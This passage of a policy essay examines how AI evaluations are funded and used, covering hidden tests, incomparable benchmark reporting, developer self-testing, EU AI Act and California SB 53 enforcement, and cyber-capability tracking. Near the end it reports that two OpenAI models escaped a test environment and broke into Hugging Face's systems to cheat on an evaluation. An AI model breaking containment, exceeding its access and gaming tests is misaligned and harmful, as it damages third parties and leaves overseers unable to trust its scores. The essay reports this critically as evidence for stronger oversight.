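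Tests cannot easily provide that proof. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that many safety arguments assume that a model which does not show a dangerous ability during testing probably can't use it to cause harm, and that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. If testers miss an ability, or if it appears suddenly, a reassuring result could be worse than none. Nate Soares told Cotra he had no idea whether the new tests would do more good than harm, and worried that they would create a false sense of security. Leicht lists the "normalization of inaction" among the political risks of evaluations. Officials may learn to ignore worrying results if they repeatedly see them lead to nothing.

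Defenders of testing reply that the law decides who must prove what, and that tests are useful whoever has the burden of proof. The United States has regulated drugs both ways. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after a set period unless the government objected. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for approval and show that the drug works. Both rules required trials, and the stricter one made them more important. Experienced evaluators could also make a strict AI law easier to pass, because legislators would not have to invent the tests from scratch.

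That is a good answer to the claim that testing prevents regulation. It is less convincing to someone who thinks no available test could show that a superintelligent system is safe. For that person, putting the burden on developers would mean a ban until the science improved, and more money for today's tests would not change that.

The objection strengthens the case for making developers pay. If the law required them to prove safety, they would have to fund the proof, as drug companies fund trials. Someone else would still have to write the tests.

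### Paying for a hidden test

A hidden test is closer to a club good than an open test is, so its keeper can charge for each use. Suppose six developers each release a model every two months. If a hidden test cost $2 million to build and lasted eight months, the evaluator could use it to assess 24 models and recover the cost by charging about $83,000 for each. If the evaluator replaced the test every month, it could charge for only three models, and the fee would rise to about $667,000. Wohnig and colleagues suggest combining modest fees with public funding for academic participants, and having NIST, MLCommons or a new non-profit act as host.

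However, a hidden test requires more trust than a public one, and fees do not provide it. Sceptics can rerun a public test, but with a hidden one they have to trust that the keeper wrote fair questions, corrected the faulty ones and did not leak any to a customer. Truong and colleagues raise this concern about Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also tests their models. That data could resemble the test even if nobody intended to cheat.

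Developers could pay to have their models tested, while taxpayers or donors paid a separate team to inspect the questions. For ordinary subjects, the organization running the test could also publish old questions once they were no longer useful, so that anyone could check its past work. Hazardous questions can never be published, so their inspectors would need permission to see them, and might come from another country's testing institute. The tests that most need secrecy are therefore the least suited to funding from developers' fees and have the strongest claim on public money.

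## What the public and regulators lose without shared evaluations

If nobody paid for another shared test, developers would still test their own models because they need the results, but everyone else would depend on what developers chose to measure and release. This has already happened in parts of the field, so some of the losses are documented. We can only guess at others, because they depend on what a missing test would have shown.

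### Scores that don't match up

A buyer choosing between two models needs scores from the same test. Baack and colleagues studied developers' 2025 announcements and found that most benchmarks appeared in only one company's publicity. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. If each announcement included a given benchmark independently of the others, two picked at random would both report AIME 2025 only 22% of the time (0.468²) and the tenth benchmark 6% of the time.

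Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers increasingly write the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own model, and more than half dated from 2025. Developers also seem willing to keep using tests with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after the report.

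None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety or bias, mostly because the researchers studied announcements and left out system cards, where developers usually report such results.

Safety test results are also hard to compare. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, found that tests often give their measures the same name, such as "safety score", but use different judges and add up the results differently. Suppose a model answers ten prompts in each of ten hazard categories and gives one bad answer in each of five categories. One benchmark could correctly report that 95% of the model's answers were safe, and another that it was safe in 50% of categories.

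*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some good evidence on the other side by showing that statisticians can compare many models that never took the same test. Its method applies the idea behind item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's two results show how the tests differ in difficulty, so statisticians can put A and C on one scale. The study also found no statistically significant evidence that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks or reported scores selectively. It tested for this by comparing estimates from nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for with estimates from ten that they had not. With so few benchmarks, it could have missed a modest effect.

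A buyer can therefore still get a rough idea of general ability. But the method needs models like B, which somebody has to run on both tests. The set-up also has to be similar, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains. Much of this comparable data comes from independent testers who run every model in the same way, and there is less of it since Princeton stopped adding models to its agent leaderboard. Dangerous skills have far fewer overlapping scores.

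### What developers leave untested

Developers' own staff ran 68% of the evaluations in the system cards that the ICML study mapped, so developers largely decide what gets tested before a release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, examined what developers tell the public about seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic if it described no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

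That gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it had tested for bias. But a developer's release report scored zero for any topic it left out.

Changes over time are better evidence. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early OPT and Llama models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest release. Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Only four models came out in the first of those quarters, so the exact size of the drop means little. The average across all seven topics recovered somewhat in late 2025, from 0.28 in one quarter to 0.66 in the next.

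The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that companies run these evaluations if they help sell the product, if they affect business results "or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies "just don't report anything" about it. Ten interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the answers are consistent with the decline in reporting.

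A shared test would fill only some of these gaps. Outsiders can test a chatbot for bias if they have access to it, but they cannot work out what a company paid its content moderators, a subject that only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned. They also struggle to estimate a model's emissions without knowing where its data centres are. Getting this information requires a duty to disclose it, not more money for benchmarks.

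The study excluded dangers such as biological weapons. It recorded whether a report described an evaluation but didn't judge the evaluation's quality. It documents what the public isn't told about social effects, and we can't assume that danger testing follows the same pattern.

### What outsiders can check

Even a detailed report leaves readers unsure whether to believe it. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Such an assessment can show how a model answered certain questions, but not whether the company held back worse results. Developers that share more than this usually do so under individual contracts, and they can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

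The same report ranks audits on a scale of one to four by how much auditors must take on trust. At level four, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice is at level one, and levels three and four aren't yet technically possible.

Short access periods also limit what outside evaluators can test. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025, and warned that it had tested the model only with simple scaffolds. More time doesn't guarantee a fuller report, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn study showed.

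A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much readers depend on the developer. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI updated it to clarify which of its alignment tests its staff had built after training the model. A good score is less convincing if the test already existed during training, because the test may have influenced the model. OpenAI recorded the change openly, but readers of the first version could hardly have worked out on their own which tests were built after training.

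Outside evaluators sometimes publish unflattering results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model answered 99% of harmless prompts correctly but refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best performers on the same test. A single developer's report rarely offers this sort of comparison. SecureBio could make it because it had used one test on several companies' models.

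### Where the law depends on tests

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model itself, using criteria that include benchmark results. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks.

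For now, classification depends mainly on the count of training operations, because it is easy to apply and never saturates. But the count becomes less accurate as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only a ninth of that in two years, and would no longer fall under the presumption. The Commission must update the thresholds and benchmarks to keep pace, and it will need good tests to decide where to set them.

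Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The law doesn't supply the tests. An official code of practice, which many leading developers have signed, also leaves each company to define its own risk levels.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies even more on the developer. It applies most fully to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework explaining the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send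 the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and information that could threaten public safety. It does not require any particular test or give the state power to run one. California can seek up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own framework, but the state has no authority over a threshold the company set too high.

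### What the Commission can test for itself

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Article 92*, on the Commission's website, its AI Office may test a model either to check a developer's compliance when the documents it has collected are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's panel of scientific experts.

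Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the test, which would help keep the questions hidden, one of the main difficulties with secret tests. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners or staff with a developer, and any contracts they have had with one over at least the past year.

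Few evaluators have been offered terms this good, but the office has limited means to use them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, compared with more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. The Commission has since advertised 40 posts in two units of the AI Office, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

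The European Commission wants outside help testing for five kinds of risk. Its main contract for that help is worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and €2 million for cyberattacks. A consortium that includes SecureBio won the first of these lots, and SecureBio (2026) says its work will last three years. If every lot lasts that long, the contract comes to about €3 million a year, roughly the earlier estimate for keeping one hard test renewed.

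SecureBio will start by adapting existing tests and will also write new ones. The existing tests include its Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 already scored about twice as high as expert virologists in 2025. In its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, the European Commission asks for new tools that are "private to the Commission". That should keep them out of training data, but a British or American tester with the same question would have to pay for its own tools. The Commission says a separate EU research programme is funding benchmarks that projects will share with developers and policymakers.

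So far the AI Office has mostly asked for documents. It sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The rules for outside evaluators were also unsettled in the summer. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified those evaluators should be.

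### When the test behind a threshold wears out

If a saturated test's questions match the ability a law covers, a near-perfect score still shows that a model has that ability, and the regulator can apply the relevant rules. But the regulator can't tell how far the model's ability exceeds the test's difficulty. In the simple item response model described earlier, an AI model four units above a test's difficulty gets 98% of the questions right, and one six units above gets 99.8%. Those scores would be hard to tell apart on a 100-question test. When the questions are well matched to the models, the same two-unit difference separates scores of 50% and 88%.

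In biology, good tests are already scarcest for the threshold that is hardest to apply. Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its assessments now concentrate on a higher threshold, at which a model could replace or speed up expert researchers, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for that threshold dated from a system card published in May 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

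If no suitable test exists, a regulator could treat a model as above the threshold until someone shows otherwise. OpenAI did this voluntarily with GPT-6 Astra, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the highest level of danger in its own framework. A rule like this errs on the side of safety and gives developers a reason to fund better tests. But as more models reached the top of the old test, the regulator would have to treat them all alike, including those that only just reached it.

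When the developer owns the test, a regulator's best option is probably to keep using it but check the result. The regulator could rerun the test with its own scaffold and add questions the developer has never seen. The Commission has the access to do this. The July regulation's list of what the Commission can inspect does not mention the developer's test questions, but the Commission can request documents separately. California has no comparable power, so it would have to accept the developer's summary or change the law.

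Neither approach lets a regulator compare two companies that use different private tests. One company might set its danger threshold at 60% on its own test and the other at 80% on a harder one, and a regulator could not tell which was being more careful without running both models on both tests.

### Warning time

A difficult test can also show what a cheap model will soon be able to do. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025), Ben Cottier pointed out that reasoning models do better when more money is spent running them, while the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls rapidly. An expensive run therefore reveals an ability before most people can afford it. Cottier thought that testing new models thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year, and that without it we might not foresee large, imminent effects.

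Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today will cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. The number of years it takes for a cost C to fall to a budget B is

t = ln(C / B) / ln(13)

The cost of getting a given capability from a model falls tenfold about every 11 months. If a model can do something dangerous only when an evaluator spends $100,000 on a run, an evaluator with a limit of $10,000 a run will see it about 11 months late. By then, anyone else with $10,000 and access to a similar model can do it too. Spending $100,000 would reveal the danger about 11 months before that point, but writing the test uses up some of that time. If an evaluator notices today that a test is missing and takes eight months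 to write it, only three of those months are left.

These figures depend heavily on how fast costs fall. If costs fall fivefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, a $10,000 result would still cost $400 after two years. Cottier's range ran from ninefold to 900-fold, and Cottier was unsure whether the trend would continue. Lower running costs also don't give attackers access if the only models with the ability have strong safeguards. The argument applies best to abilities that soon appear in models anyone can download.

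A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. Astra is the clearest recent example of a warning that worked. OpenAI paid for and ran its own expensive tests, chose to tell the public about the result before release, and said in *Path to Astra* that it would initially limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. Shared tests could plausibly give governments similar notice about less forthcoming companies, but there is no documented case of a government acting earlier because a public body had paid for an expensive test.

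### Tracing cyberattack skills through developers' reports

AI models' cyberattack skills are a good example of what outsiders can and cannot learn from developers' reports, because these skills are improving quickly and every leading developer tests for them.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names four of its tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. ExploitBench is Carnegie Mellon's public test. OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 are named after a Google programme for finding bugs in open-source software and a version of Mozilla's web browser, so their raw material is public, but the scores depend on how Anthropic ran the tests. The card reports that the two models match or beat the older Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, and that Mythos 5.1 does much better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. Readers can therefore see a clear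 upward trend within one company.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), citing the security company NeuralTrust AI, reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The American and British governments had used that benchmark to assess Kimi K3 in July. Less than two months later, it could no longer show how capable the strongest model was. Mathrubhumi also described Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level, but OpenAI had earlier said only that it could not rule this out. A legislator who read only Mathrubhumi's report would have thought the finding was more definite than the tests supported.

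Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro is older and harder to compare with these. It relied mainly on hacking challenges Google had built for its own use. The model solved nearly all the hard challenges in the original set, and Google had already started on a more difficult set. A high score on the first set and a low score on the second are both useful to Google, which can run its next model on them, but an outsider can learn very little from them about whether Gemini was ahead of Claude.

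The companies also interpret their results differently. OpenAI sorts models into named levels, and Google has its own "critical capability levels". *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic's policy since February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk. That may be more sensible for the company, since no single score can show whether a model is dangerous, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed points to compare.

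An outsider could tell from these reports that the models were getting better at attacking computer systems, but would find it difficult to say which company's model was the most dangerous, or by how much. ExploitBench is the only evaluation Anthropic and OpenAI share, and a perfect score on it leaves no room to measure further improvement.

Scores can also mislead when a model cheats. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation, according to Stan. A model that steals the answers can get an excellent score whether or not it has the skill being tested. Only someone with the full record of the run can detect the cheating, and readers of a system card don't have that record.

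The two governments that assessed Kimi K3 have a better comparison than any developer has, but they published the strongest American models' results only as a group.

### How much harm is on record

All of this shows that information was missing or confusing. People who suffered because of it are harder to find. Anyone who chose o3 because of its December 2024 mathematics score, or Llama 4 because of a score from a different version, relied on a score that did not reflect the product's performance. Both discrepancies are well documented, but we can only infer how many buyers made a worse choice as a result and what it cost them.

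The break-in at Hugging Face harmed another company. It happened while the models were being tested, so a shortage of tests was not the immediate cause. Better containment would have prevented it, and an independent check of OpenAI's test environment might have found the weakness first.

The most serious fear is that a regulator will clear a dangerous model because nobody had a test that could reveal the danger. There is no known case of this, but that is only mildly reassuring. The EU's powers are four months old, and a regulator without the right test could not notice its mistake until something went wrong.

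### Can regulators get the results anyway?

Some people would reply that it is acceptable for the public not to know, as long as regulators can see what they need. The FDA reviews drug companies' confidential data, and patients rely on its decisions without reading the files. Testers at UK AISI and its American counterpart already have access to unreleased models by agreement, and the Commission can now compel access. Keeping the details of hacking and biology evaluations from the public is often the right policy.

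This is a good reply to the complaint that developers keep their results to themselves, but a regulator can only obtain results that somebody has produced. No developer has results comparing its model with all its rivals on the same hidden test. The Commission has the legal power to make that comparison itself, but would need enough staff and unspoiled tests. The FDA is in a stronger position because it can require the trials it needs.

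Regulators also depend on outsiders to tell them what to investigate. An alert from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts can set off an investigation, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. The panel and the complainants will have less evidence if developers keep the only good measurements private.

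Access to evaluation results is also uneven. California gets summaries, Britain relies on agreements that companies could end, and most countries have neither powers nor agreements. The Commission's private results are unavailable to a hospital in Nairobi that wants to know whether a model is reliable, and to insurers and investors who might otherwise pressure a careless developer.

Finally, people outside government need to be able to check the regulator. When officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, its staff could keep testing, but nobody outside government could judge whether they were testing well or whether ministers were ignoring them. The Commission's July regulation has detailed rules on protecting business secrets, but its chapter on evaluations doesn't require anyone to publish results. A regulator could withhold the dangerous details and still publish where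 each model falls on a common scale, when it was tested, and how much effort went into the test. Buyers and legislators could then compare models without the test questions being revealed to attackers.
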